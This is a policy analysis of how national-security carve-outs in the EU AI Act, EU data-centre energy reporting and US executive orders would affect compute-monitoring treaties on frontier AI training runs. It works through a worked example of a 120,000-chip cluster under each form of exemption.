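# National-security exemptions in AI laws and what they suggest about the scope of AI treaties

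## What the exemptions are and why they matter for compute monitoring

A national-security exemption, or carve-out, is a clause or scope limit in an AI law that keeps military, defence or national-security activity outside the law's duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studies the rules that places such as the European Union, Japan, Brazil and Kenya apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It reports that carve-outs for defence and national security recur across its sample, but it does not count them because its data exclude defence and security rules. Governments often do not publish those rules, so an outsider cannot tell a secret rule from a missing one. The sample also omits the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

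The exemptions matter outside domestic law because several researchers have proposed international agreements on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Many of these proposals would limit or track the training of such systems by monitoring the chips used. This monitoring can reassure member states only if it covers chips held by governments as well as companies. Yet domestic AI laws usually exempt the government's own security work. Anyone drafting a treaty would have to consider whether these exemptions also indicate what governments would refuse in one.

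### Compute, training runs and FLOP thresholds

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses "compute" to mean both the hardware used to develop AI and the number of operations that hardware performs. The hardware consists of specialised processors, such as NVIDIA's H100 and Google's TPU, installed by the thousand in data centres. Operations are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, while FLOP per second measures the speed of the machine.

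A training run is a computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches risks from advanced AI. The treaty's broad definition of a training run covers both the first large run on general data and later rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Inference, which means using a finished model to answer users' questions, runs on the same kinds of chip as training, so the presence of chips in a building does not show whether anyone is training a model there.

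Lawmakers and treaty drafters use the FLOP total to determine when a legal duty applies. According to Schwab and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 state law, sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. The far stricter draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. They would prefer to limit models by what the models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use operations, which a developer can estimate in advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models every year.

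Chips are also easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

### What a monitoring regime would ask for

A monitoring regime lets an outside body receive and check declarations about compute or training runs. In the low-technology version that Scher and Thiergart describe, each country declares where its AI data centres are, counts the chips in them and keeps a register up to date. Inspectors then visit to look for a random sample of the registered chips, and may leave cameras to show that nobody moves them. Scher and Thiergart consider this feasible with existing technology but politically difficult, because countries would have to let foreign inspectors in.

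Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. To make that checkable, a data centre keeps a log of its work, and a verifier tests the log, for instance by rerunning part of the declared work. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. On-site inspections have a loose precedent in New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points to. The treaty provided for 18 inspections a year, with the narrow task of counting and checking particular hardware.

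In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks. The verifier has to establish that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules, and that no undeclared uses exist, whether in hidden data centres or in known ones. By "large-scale" they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They argue that a regime is only as robust as its weakest part, since a state that wanted to cheat would choose the route least likely to be detected.

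Exempting government-held chips from a treaty would matter greatly for compute monitoring, because a state could carry out a large run on them without hiding anything or breaking a rule. It could also take over a company's data centre. Inspectors could then no longer monitor those machines, even though nothing about them had physically changed.

The size of this gap is uncertain. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist, but expected this might change as governments saw the strategic stakes. Scher and Thiergart plan for such a future by assuming that states will take part in the major AI projects and that the most likely cheaters are states with billions of dollars to spend.

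*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reverses the usual exemption by recommending compute monitoring for military AI specifically, on the ground that limits on general-purpose models raise more objections about innovation, privacy and competitiveness. The case rests partly on a hypothesis that scale and risk are more closely correlated in military systems than in AI generally. Even if that is right, the scheme would need a way to tell military training from civilian training on identical chips, the same distinction an exemption requires.

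### Four forms of exemption

A purpose-based exemption depends on what a system is used for, regardless of who runs it. The EU AI Act, which Schwab and colleagues call the clearest case, excludes systems that reach the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The word "exclusively" matters because a general-purpose model can serve both an army and a hospital.

An entity-based exemption depends on who owns or runs the system, regardless of its use. A law might, for example, exempt the defence ministry and the intelligence services by name. Real clauses often don't fit this definition neatly. Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* criticised President Biden's executive order on AI and a draft policy for federal agencies for largely exempting the security services, including much of the FBI and of the Department of Homeland Security.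 The article also describes a carve-out for "national security systems", a US legal category that depends partly on what a system does, so the exemption does not seem purely entity-based.

The same choice comes up in hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices that would enforce agreed rules on AI chips themselves and considers whether chips should be required to have them based on their intended end use or their end user.

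Some laws exempt governments without mentioning them. If a duty begins when a developer places a model on the market, a ministry that trains a model for its own staff never incurs the duty. Searching the statute for the word "defence" would not reveal this exemption. A related gap applies to private developers as well as governments. Schwab and colleagues found that, in their sample, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and that binding duties elsewhere mostly fall on those who deploy, buy or host AI. Those duties scarcely apply to training runs, whoever owns the data centre.

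The remaining form is the discretionary waiver, in which the law covers everybody but an official may exempt a particular project. For example, a minister could sign an order excusing one defence training run from a reporting rule. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues gives its technical body a similar power for civilian purposes. The body could approve exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology or self-driving vehicles, subject to a veto by the treaty's executive council. Somebody at least has to request a waiver, so an authority learns that the project exists, whereas under a purpose-based clause the owner may simply conclude that the law does not apply.

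### The example cluster

A single example makes the clauses easier to compare. Take a cluster of 120,000 chips of the H100 class, all training one model for 90 days. Scher and colleagues give the speed of one H100 as 989 trillion FLOP per second in a common 16-bit number format, or roughly 10^15. The sums are then:

- Peak speed: 120,000 × 10^15 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second.
- Duration: 90 × 86,400 ≈ 7.8 × 10^6 seconds.
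- Training total at 40% utilisation: 1.2 × 10^20 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 0.4 ≈ 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP.
- Power: 120,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 170 megawatts.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The 40% is an assumption. Scher and colleagues describe 50% as realistic but optimistic, which would make the total about 4.7 × 10^26. The choice makes little legal difference, because the run passes California's 10^26 threshold at any utilisation above about 11%. At 40%, it would pass the draft treaty's 10^24 prohibition threshold after about six hours and California's after 24 days.

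The 1.4 kilowatts per chip is also an assumption, and includes each chip's share of servers, networking and cooling. The resulting site is big but much smaller than the largest. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses gigawatt-scale data centres, about six times as large as this site, when estimating how quickly a state could build a frontier site.

Scher and colleagues judge that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their physical footprint and power draw. Foreign governments would therefore probably know about a data centre of that size, whoever owned it. But Baker and colleagues warn that determining what a data centre is used for is a large step beyond locating it. Whether the owner has to tell anyone about a training run there depends on the law.

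The cluster could belong to a company that trains a model for general sale, a contractor that works only for a defence ministry, or the ministry itself. The table starts from a hypothetical law that requires a report on every training run above 10^26 FLOP, then adds each form of exemption in turn. In the row on market release, the duty to report begins only when the model goes on the market.

| Exemption in the law | Company | Contractor | Ministry |
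|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reports | Reports | Reports |
| Purpose-based, for exclusively defence use | Reports | Exempt | Exempt when the model is for defence |
| Entity-based, for the defence ministry | Reports | Reports, unless the clause extends to contractors | Exempt |
| Trigger at market release | Reports at release | Depends on whether delivery to the ministry counts as release | Never reports |
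| Discretionary waiver | Reports unless excused | Reports unless excused | Reports unless excused |

The contractor's column varies most, so it is often the best place to see what a clause does. The timing of reports also matters, because a company that reports only at release does so after the 90 days are over, which is too late for a treaty meant to stop a run or watch it in progress.

### From domestic law to treaties

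The inference that a government will exempt from a treaty what it exempts at home has some intuitive force. A domestic regulator belongs to the same state as the army, and its staff can hold security clearances. If a government will not let even that regulator examine a defence cluster, it seems unlikely to admit inspectors who answer to an international body or a rival power. Baker and colleagues also note that, historically, verification methods have had to avoid leaks that would create serious security risks to be politically acceptable.

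Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans* asserts that most international agreements also contain a national-security exception, which gives the military's use of AI a safe harbour. This is limited evidence about treaties, because it is a remark in a commentary on surveillance and does not distinguish arms control treaties, which cover military equipment, from agreements on trade or human rights.

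Using domestic exemptions to predict what states would accept in a treaty requires two assumptions. The first is that the exemptions reflect a settled refusal to allow outside inspection, though they may have other causes, such as limits on the lawmaker's own powers. The second is that states would still refuse if the stakes changed. Finke attributes the acceptance of international inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a strong belief in the danger of nuclear war, and assumes that states ready to negotiate limits on AI would regard its risks as comparable. A treaty can also give a government information about other states' facilities in return for opening its own, which a domestic law does not do.

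If the inference is right, then in the example cluster the company would have to report its run to the treaty body, but the ministry would not. Whether the contractor had to report would depend on the wording of the domestic exemption.

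## The EU AI Act and European data-centre reporting

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used for military, defence or national-security purposes. A second European rule, which has drawn less attention, requires operators of data centres above a fairly small size to report their owner, location and power demand to a European database. It also exempts defence. This rule is closer than the AI Act to the declarations that a compute treaty would need, because it governs buildings full of computers rather than products on a market.

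### The text of Article 2(3)

Under the first clause of Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law and does not affect the member states' competence (their legal power to make rules) over national security. This follows from Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, one of the EU's founding treaties, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU can legislate only where the member states have given it the power, so the clause partly restates a limit that would exist anyway. The clause applies whatever type of entity a state entrusts with national-security tasks, so it can cover a private contractor.

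Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, quotes the central sentence of the Act's main exclusion. Under that sentence, a system falls outside the Act to the extent that its placing on the market, putting into service or use serves only military, defence or national-security purposes. Placing on the market means first supplying a product in the EU. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, including the developer's own use. The exclusion applies whether or not the system has been modified, so an army may adapt a commercial product, and it applies "regardless of the type of entity" carrying out the activity.

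The last part of Article 2(3) concerns AI systems that are not placed on the market or put into service in the EU, but whose output is used there. The Act normally covers these systems, so that a company cannot avoid it by running a system abroad and sending the results to European clients. It exempts them if their output is used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An allied intelligence service could therefore run a system at home and share the results with a member state without bringing the system under the Act.

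Much depends on the word "exclusively". The AI Act's *Recital 24* works through the cases in which a system has more than one purpose or changes purpose. (A recital is an explanatory statement at the head of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital does not bind anyone by itself.)

| History of the system | Effect under Recital 24 |
|---|---|
| Its only purpose is military, defence or national security | Outside the Act |
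| The provider supplies it for defence and also for policing or civilian work | Inside the Act, and the provider must comply, though defence bodies may still use it for defence outside the Act |
| A defence system later serves a civilian, humanitarian or policing purpose, even temporarily | Inside the Act, and whoever uses it for the new purpose must make it comply |
| A civilian system later serves a defence purpose | The defence use is outside the Act |

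If a defence ministry lent its logistics system to a flood-relief agency, the Act would thus apply to that use, and the agency would be responsible for compliance. But Article 2(3) sets up no procedure for claiming the exclusion. An owner that considers its system exclusively military does not have to notify any authority or get its approval.

The line between national security and public security is also hard to draw, which matters because the Act covers police work. The EU Court of Justice has defined national security as protecting a state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against terrorism. EU law defines public security in very similar terms, according to Verfassungsblog, and the Court separates the two mainly by how serious and specific the threat is. That test can work for a particular surveillance order, but a developer cannot apply it years earlier,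 while building the product. A supplier that wants to sell to both the police and an intelligence service may therefore need two versions of its system, only one of which has to comply with the Act.

### How the clause grew

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a much narrower exclusion in April 2021, covering only AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The Council, in which the member states' governments sit, added defence and national security in its negotiating position of December 2022, along with the words about the type of entity. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 limited the exclusion to military purposes.

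The three institutions settled the difference in closed negotiations known as trilogues, and Verfassungsblog dates the final clause to the last stages of those talks. The final text includes the governments' list of purposes and their wording on entities, and it keeps the word "exclusively" from the Commission's draft.

Governments had already sought an exclusion almost identical to the AI Act's in 2021, in a proposed regulation on the privacy of electronic communications that never became law. That exclusion also covered both public and private bodies. Verfassungsblog interprets both clauses as a response to the Court of Justice, which had been narrowing what governments could do in the name of national security.

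This history gives some support to drawing conclusions about treaties from domestic exemptions, because the governments that pushed for a broad exemption are the ones that would have to sign a treaty. But their dispute with the Court was about surveillance and access to personal data, and they were not responding to any proposal to count chips.

### The conflict with the Court of Justice

The most important judgment is *La Quadrature du Net* of October 2020. French and Belgian laws had required telecoms and internet companies to keep data about their customers' communications. The governments argued that national security exempted these laws from EU law, but the Court disagreed. According to Verfassungsblog's summary, the national-security exception covers only government activity that involves no private actor. Where a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law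 touches, EU law applies and the Court may review the measure.

The AI Act does not apply to a system with an exclusively military purpose, whether a ministry's own programmers or a contractor develops it. Verfassungsblog concludes that this exclusion arguably contradicts the case law, which it treats as part of the EU's primary law and therefore superior to a regulation such as the Act. If so, a future judgment could narrow the exclusion.

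The AI Act's military exclusion may not contradict *La Quadrature du Net*. That case concerned governments that wanted to avoid an EU law already binding on telecoms companies. With the AI Act, the EU legislature itself decided that a new law would not cover military suppliers, and it is not obliged to regulate everything it could. On this view, the judgment limits what a member state may do alone, and the exclusion is an ordinary choice about scope. Until someone brings a case, the Commission and national authorities have to decide how strictly to read the exclusion.

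The disagreement affects how much we can infer from the clause about governments' attitudes. If the exclusion only reflected the limits of the EU's powers, it would be weak evidence of what governments would accept in a treaty, because states use their own powers when they sign one. The Court's narrower reading suggests that the EU could have regulated at least some private suppliers of national-security systems. The governments chose to leave them out, and that choice is better evidence of reluctance than the competence clause.

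Several civil-society groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the European Disability Forum, criticized the exclusion. According to Verfassungsblog, they fear that governments will invoke national security for systems that have little to do with it, such as some used in border management. Member states share no common definition of national security, which makes this easier. Verfassungsblog also cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent for governments using national security to avoid EU oversight.

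Recital 24 justifies the military and national-security parts of the exclusion separately. It bases the military and defence part on Article 4(2), the special character of defence policy, and public international law, which it describes as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. It bases the national-security part on the states' sole responsibility for national security, the operational needs of the security services, and the national rules that already bind those services. Supporters can add that a defence ministry sets its own testing and certification requirements when it buys equipment.

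These replies are stronger for weapons than for training runs. The law of armed conflict restricts how a soldier may use a system against a target, but it has no rule about the size of a computation. Procurement tests protect the buyer, and the buyer usually keeps the results private. Neither gives other states information about what a defence computing cluster is doing.

Other European laws still apply to AI systems that the Act excludes. Data-protection law also exempts national security, but the Court has limited that exemption, so Verfassungsblog argues that a system using personal data first gathered by an internet company remains covered. Only systems that process no personal data, or only the data of people outside the EU, fall entirely outside data-protection law. The European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security, although the Council of Europe's newer convention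 on AI, which the EU helped negotiate, has its own exclusion. These laws protect individuals, so a data-protection authority could ask whose messages a ministry had put into a training set but would have no reason to record how many chips the ministry used.

Verfassungsblog also doubts that many developers will use the exclusion. Defence technology often starts with commercial suppliers, and a product sold only to security agencies may not earn back the cost of a separate version. The Act's requirements are fairly basic anyway, with many exceptions for law enforcement. This argument is plausible for software that a company hopes to sell widely, but less convincing for a very large training run that a ministry pays for in full, because the developer then needs no other customer.

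### General-purpose models and the market trigger

The main exclusion covers "AI systems", while the Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot or a targeting tool. When the drafters wanted to exclude both, as in Article 2(6) on scientific research, they wrote "AI systems or AI models". On a literal reading, a general-purpose model is therefore not exempt from the Act merely because its only user is an army.

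A ministry has two answers to this. It can cite the competence clause, which limits the whole Act, including the chapter on models. It can also argue that the model duties do not apply, because they cover only providers who place a model on the market.

The duties are heaviest for models with systemic risk, meaning models powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The example cluster would pass that threshold after about 58 hours and reach about 37 times that amount by the end of its 90 days. EUbusiness reports that providers of such models must notify the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, "without delay". They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the model against theft.

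Article 52 requires developers to give notice within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. Developers plan their chip use well in advance, so they can know this before training starts. The company in the example could therefore have to notify while its chips were still running, earlier than if release alone triggered the duty. But the duty still depends on an intention to supply the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the Act does not require anyone to register a training run as such.

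The duties also don't depend on where a model is trained. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that when another firm builds a model into its own system, the original developer keeps the model duties unless that developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. A company could train a model in Finland and sell it only in Asia without having to notify the Commission, while a model trained in Texas and sold in Finland would be covered. A treaty that monitored compute would instead have to start from where the machines are.

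The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets who counts as a provider under these rules, what counts as placing a model on the market, and when a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. The guidelines are not legally binding, so a court could read the terms differently.

Recital 97 of the Act provides the most direct test for a ministry that trains a model for its own staff. Under this recital, the model duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model purely internally, if the use is not essential to a product or service for third parties and does not affect people's rights. A model that plans tank maintenance would meet these conditions, but one that selects people for surveillance would not, because it affects their rights.

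Recital 97 also treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use. Taken alone, this could cover a ministry that turned its model into a tool for its analysts. But if the tool served exclusively defence or national security, the main exclusion would take it outside the Act, and the ministry would argue that the model was excluded too. It could also rely on the competence clause. A ministry that trained a model for its own use would almost certainly have no obligations to the Commission, although no single clause states this plainly.

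The contractor's position is less settled. Delivering a finished model to one paying customer looks like commercial supply, and the type of customer does not obviously matter. But the Act's definition of a provider includes a public authority that has a model developed for it. If the ministry commissions the model, supplies the data and keeps the result, the ministry may be the provider, and it does not place the model on any market. The contractor's position could depend on who owns the model under the contract.

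The European Commission says it has been able to enforce the model duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

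The documents record the computing resources used and how long training took. An international body would find these figures useful, and a company that sells in the EU must already be able to produce them for an authority outside its own national government. The evaluation powers let officials examine the model through technical access or its source code, but do not provide for visits to data centres to count the chips.

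### The data-centre exclusion in the Energy Efficiency Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023), known as the Energy Efficiency Directive, comes closer to a chip register than the AI Act does. Article 12 requires member states to make data centres publish information about their energy performance. It also creates a European database. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), a binding act that the European Commission adopted under powers the directive gave it, sets out the details.

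The duty starts at 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, which is the combined nominal demand of servers, storage and network equipment. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100-class chip, that is fewer than 400 chips. The example cluster would exceed the threshold a few hundred times over. The first reports were due in September 2024, the next in May 2025, and one has followed every year since. Each contains, among other things:

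- the names and contact details of the owner and the operator
- the local administrative unit where the building stands
- the month in which the data centre began operating
- the installed IT power and the floor area of the computer rooms
- the total energy consumption, with the share of the IT equipment measured separately.

An operator with several locations must file a separate report for each and keep records of its measuring points and devices for at least ten years. The European Commission sees every report, and each member state sees those from its own territory. The public sees only national and EU totals, because the regulation treats the figures for individual sites as commercially confidential.

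Europe therefore has two parts of a monitoring regime for civilian data centres: a declaration of where large computing sites are, and an authority above the state that can read it. If a site reported 150 megawatts of IT power, an official could estimate that it might hold roughly 100,000 H100-class chips. The official could not confirm this from the report, because ordinary cloud servers use power too and the report does not include chip counts, chip models or a list of training runs.

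The reports would also arrive too late to help supervise a training run. They cover the previous calendar year, so if the example cluster trained from January to March 2026, the figures would be due in May 2027. The run would have used about 370 gigawatt-hours, but the annual total would combine that with the energy the chips used afterwards.

Article 12(2) of the European Union's directive excludes data centres that are "used for" defence and civil protection, or that provide services "exclusively" for those purposes. As in the AI Act, the exclusion depends on purpose, but it applies to a whole site rather than a product. A company's data centre can qualify if it serves the armed forces. Ownership by a defence ministry does not exempt an ordinary office data centre unless its work counts as defence.

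The word "exclusively" clearly limits the exemption for data centres that provide services to others, but less clearly limits it for those "used for" defence. An operator could argue that a building in which the army uses some of the machines is "used for" defence and need not report at all. The narrower reading, that the whole site must serve defence or civil protection, fits the rest of the sentence better and would stop a large commercial site from avoiding reporting because it has one military customer.

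The list of purposes also differs from the AI Act's. It includes civil protection, which covers disaster response, but not national security. An intelligence agency outside the armed forces would have to present its work as defence or rely on Article 4(2) of the Treaty.

EUDCA, the European data-centre industry's association, notes that member states may require reports from more operators than the directive does, and that Germany bases its threshold on a site's connected power instead of its installed IT power. Member states may also widen the definition of a trade secret and so keep more information out of the reports.

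The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft that Commission officials circulated in March 2026, would write the defence exemption into the reporting rules. It would excuse operators from reporting if their data centres support the defence and civil protection of a member state, whichever member state hosts the building. For example, a Swedish site working only for the German armed forces would not have to report to the European database. Because the draft says "of a Member State", the exemption seems not to cover a site that serves, for example, American forces, although the directive's own exclusion has no such limit.

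The same draft would give each reporting data centre a public energy label. According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a revised version of July 2026 kept the exemption. At that point the member states and the Parliament had not yet scrutinised it, and the first labels were due by 15 August 2027.

The directive supports the pessimistic inference about treaties more directly than the AI Act does. It exempts defence sites even though the Commission keeps the reported facts confidential and a foreign government could often learn them from satellite images and grid connections. A treaty body that asked for chip counts and logs would be asking for much more.

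The exclusion of military data centres from the reporting law is limited evidence of what governments would accept in an AI treaty. The law aims to save energy and reuse waste heat, and leaving out a few military buildings does little to hinder that. It also offered governments no information about rivals' clusters in return for reporting their own. The exclusion may therefore reflect drafting habit as much as a considered refusal to report military sites.

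### Public supercomputers and defence work

The EU also buys its own supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which pools EU and national money. The EU has now added "AI gigafactories" to EuroHPC's tasks. The European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025) records a definition that includes facilities with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors, a number the example cluster would exceed. The change became law on 16 January 2026 with every government in favour, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) shows.

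Whether a defence ministry may use a facility depends partly on the conditions attached to the facility's funding, not on its size. EuroHPC receives money from three EU programmes: Digital Europe, Horizon Europe and the Connecting Europe Facility. When Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, began in 2021, most of its work focused exclusively on civil applications.

In November 2025, a provisional agreement before the European Parliament (2025) amended the laws behind all three funding programmes to encourage defence-related investment. A recital in the corresponding text from the European Union (2025) favours investment in "dual-use" capabilities, those with both civilian and military applications. This general aim does not entitle an army to time on a particular machine, but a rule restricting public compute to civilian use would now go against the direction of EU policy.

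On a shared machine, unlike a ministry's own cluster, someone outside the ministry has to allocate the computing time, and the EU holds part of the access time on EuroHPC machines. A large defence job would therefore be hard to conceal from the operator, even if the AI Act did not apply to the resulting system. The operator would have some knowledge of how long the job ran and how much of the machine it used, but this would not give a foreign inspector any right to that information.

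The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June, would give the Commission a larger role in government computing. Under Article 15, the Commission would monitor the EU's compute capacity to find shortages. Article 29 would require member states to assess the risks of the cloud services their public bodies use, and it expressly includes defence and national security. Member states would send the results to the Commission within three months, and the Commission could require a more secure class of service if it thought their choice inadequate.

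Article 30 would then restrict the bodies concerned to cloud providers in the three higher classes, with some exceptions. These providers would have to pass independent audits, and auditors would have access to relevant data and premises.

Defence ministries would have to tell an EU institution how they rated the sensitivity of their own computing, which is a notable request. It is easier to accept because the scheme is meant to protect European governments from foreign control over their suppliers. The auditors would examine the provider, not what a ministry was computing. The text is also only a proposal, and the governments in the Council can narrow it, as they did when they rewrote the AI Act's scope.

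### The example cluster under European law

If the example cluster stood in the EU, the results for its three owners would be as follows.

| European rule | Company selling its model | Contractor working only for a defence ministry | Defence ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties on AI systems | Apply to systems in a regulated class | Do not apply while defence is the only purpose | Do not apply while defence is the only purpose |
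| AI Act duties on general-purpose models | Apply, with notification possible before training ends | Unsettled, and dependent on the contract | Almost certainly do not apply |
| Energy Efficiency Directive reporting | Yearly report on the site | Exempt if the whole site serves defence | Exempt if the site serves defence |

The company's run would be visible to the Commission through both the AI Office, which would learn of the model, and the energy database, which would list the data centre. These reporting duties serve different purposes, and neither requires the Commission to match a particular model to a particular site. An official who did match them would still have only the company's own statements to rely on.

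The ministry's cluster could legally be missing from both sets of records. Outsiders would probably still know the site existed, but the EU would have no declaration to compare with their observations.

The contractor could lose its exemptions through ordinary business decisions. If it rented idle chips to a pharmaceutical company after the 90 days, the site would no longer provide its services exclusively for defence, and on the stricter reading of Article 12(2) it would have to report. If the contractor sold the trained model to a hospital group, it would be placing the model on the market and would have to notify the Commission, which would then learn about the training run only after it had finished.

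## United States executive orders, security memoranda and frontier-AI statutes

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's. Its federal rules come mainly from presidential orders and memoranda, and a few states have passed laws on frontier models. Requirements to report to an outside body apply to private developers. The armed forces and intelligence agencies follow separate rules issued by the president or their own leaders.

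Federal rule-makers in the United States cannot explain a military exemption by limits on their powers, as the EU could for part of its exemption, because Congress can legislate for the armed forces and the president commands them. If a federal rule leaves out the Pentagon, its drafters either wanted to exclude it or saw no need to include it.

### The definition of a national security system

Federal AI policies usually draw the line with a definition from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which sits at section 3552(b)(6)(A) of title 44 of the United States Code. A national security system is an information system that a federal agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organisation uses or operates on the agency's behalf. It must also meet one of two further conditions. One is that its function, operation or use involves at least one of the following:

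- intelligence activities
- cryptologic activities related to national security
- command and control of military forces
- equipment that is an integral part of a weapon
- work critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions.

The alternative condition is secrecy. A system qualifies, whatever it does, if the agency protects it at all times under procedures for classified information.

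The last item on the list excludes routine administrative and business applications, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. A Pentagon payroll system is therefore normally an ordinary federal system, though it could still qualify through the secrecy condition if it held classified data.

The definition combines an entity test with a purpose test. A cluster used to train a model to analyse intercepted messages would meet both if it were run by the Pentagon or by a contractor on the Pentagon's behalf. A cluster used to train a model to schedule routine vehicle repairs might fail the purpose test, even on a military base. A company training a model for general sale would fail the entity test, but a copy of its model could become part of a national security system once an intelligence agency installed it.

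The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, uses this definition in its rules on AI. Its memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024 told agencies how to manage the risks of the AI they use, and M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025 under President Trump. Neither covers AI that an agency uses as a component of a national security system. The same language model could therefore fall under OMB's rules at the Department of Veterans Affairs but outside them when the National Security Agency uses it in such a system.

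OMB also requires agencies to list their AI uses every year, but it does not require the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies to list individual uses. Even if it did, the lists would be of little use for monitoring compute, because the memoranda cover software that agencies use and do not require any agency, civilian or military, to report its chips or training runs.

### Order 14110 and the proposed reporting rule

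Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the closest the United States has come to a compute declaration. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence.

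One of the order's two reporting duties required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, the protection of the models' weights (their learned parameters) and the results of safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set a better definition, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

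Under the other duty, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order set the threshold at a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for machines in one data centre with fast connections between them. About 101,000 H100 chips would reach that threshold at their 16-bit speed, so the example cluster of 120,000 would have exceeded it.

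A cluster at the hardware threshold, running at 40% of its peak speed, would complete 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for training runs, in about 29 days. A list of reportable clusters would therefore have roughly matched the places where someone could complete a reportable training run within a month. The duty to report clusters also applied however the owner used the chips, as a compute treaty's register would.

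In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter. Companies would have reported any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including activity planned for the following six months. The company in the example would have declared its run before it began, whereas the EU's energy database would receive figures about the site more than a year later.

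The proposed rule did not clearly cover clusters owned by the federal government. It applied to US citizens and permanent residents, people located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law. Defence contractors fell into the last group, and the definition made no exception based on an organisation's customers. A federal department does not naturally fit any of these categories. The Defense Production Act supports this reading, because its definition of a "person" mentions state and local governments but not federal agencies. The Pentagon's own cluster would therefore almost certainly have stayed off the list, even without a defence exemption.

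This gap is weak evidence of reluctance. The Commerce Department and the Pentagon both answer to the president, who can find out what computers the Pentagon owns without using a law that compels private firms to report. An outside body also could not have used the reports directly, because the Defense Production Act protects confidential business information. The Commerce Department had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order it was based on.

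The reporting scheme nonetheless shows that governments can cite national security to require disclosure as well as to justify secrecy. Biden used a defence statute to learn where the largest computing clusters were because he considered what companies might do with them a security matter. A government that had the same concern about foreign clusters would have a reason to want a treaty, though it would still have to decide what to disclose in return.

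### NSM-25 and the objection to separate rules

Executive Order 14110 left the security agencies' own AI to a separate memorandum, which Biden issued in October 2024 as National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, classifies NSM-25 as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector.

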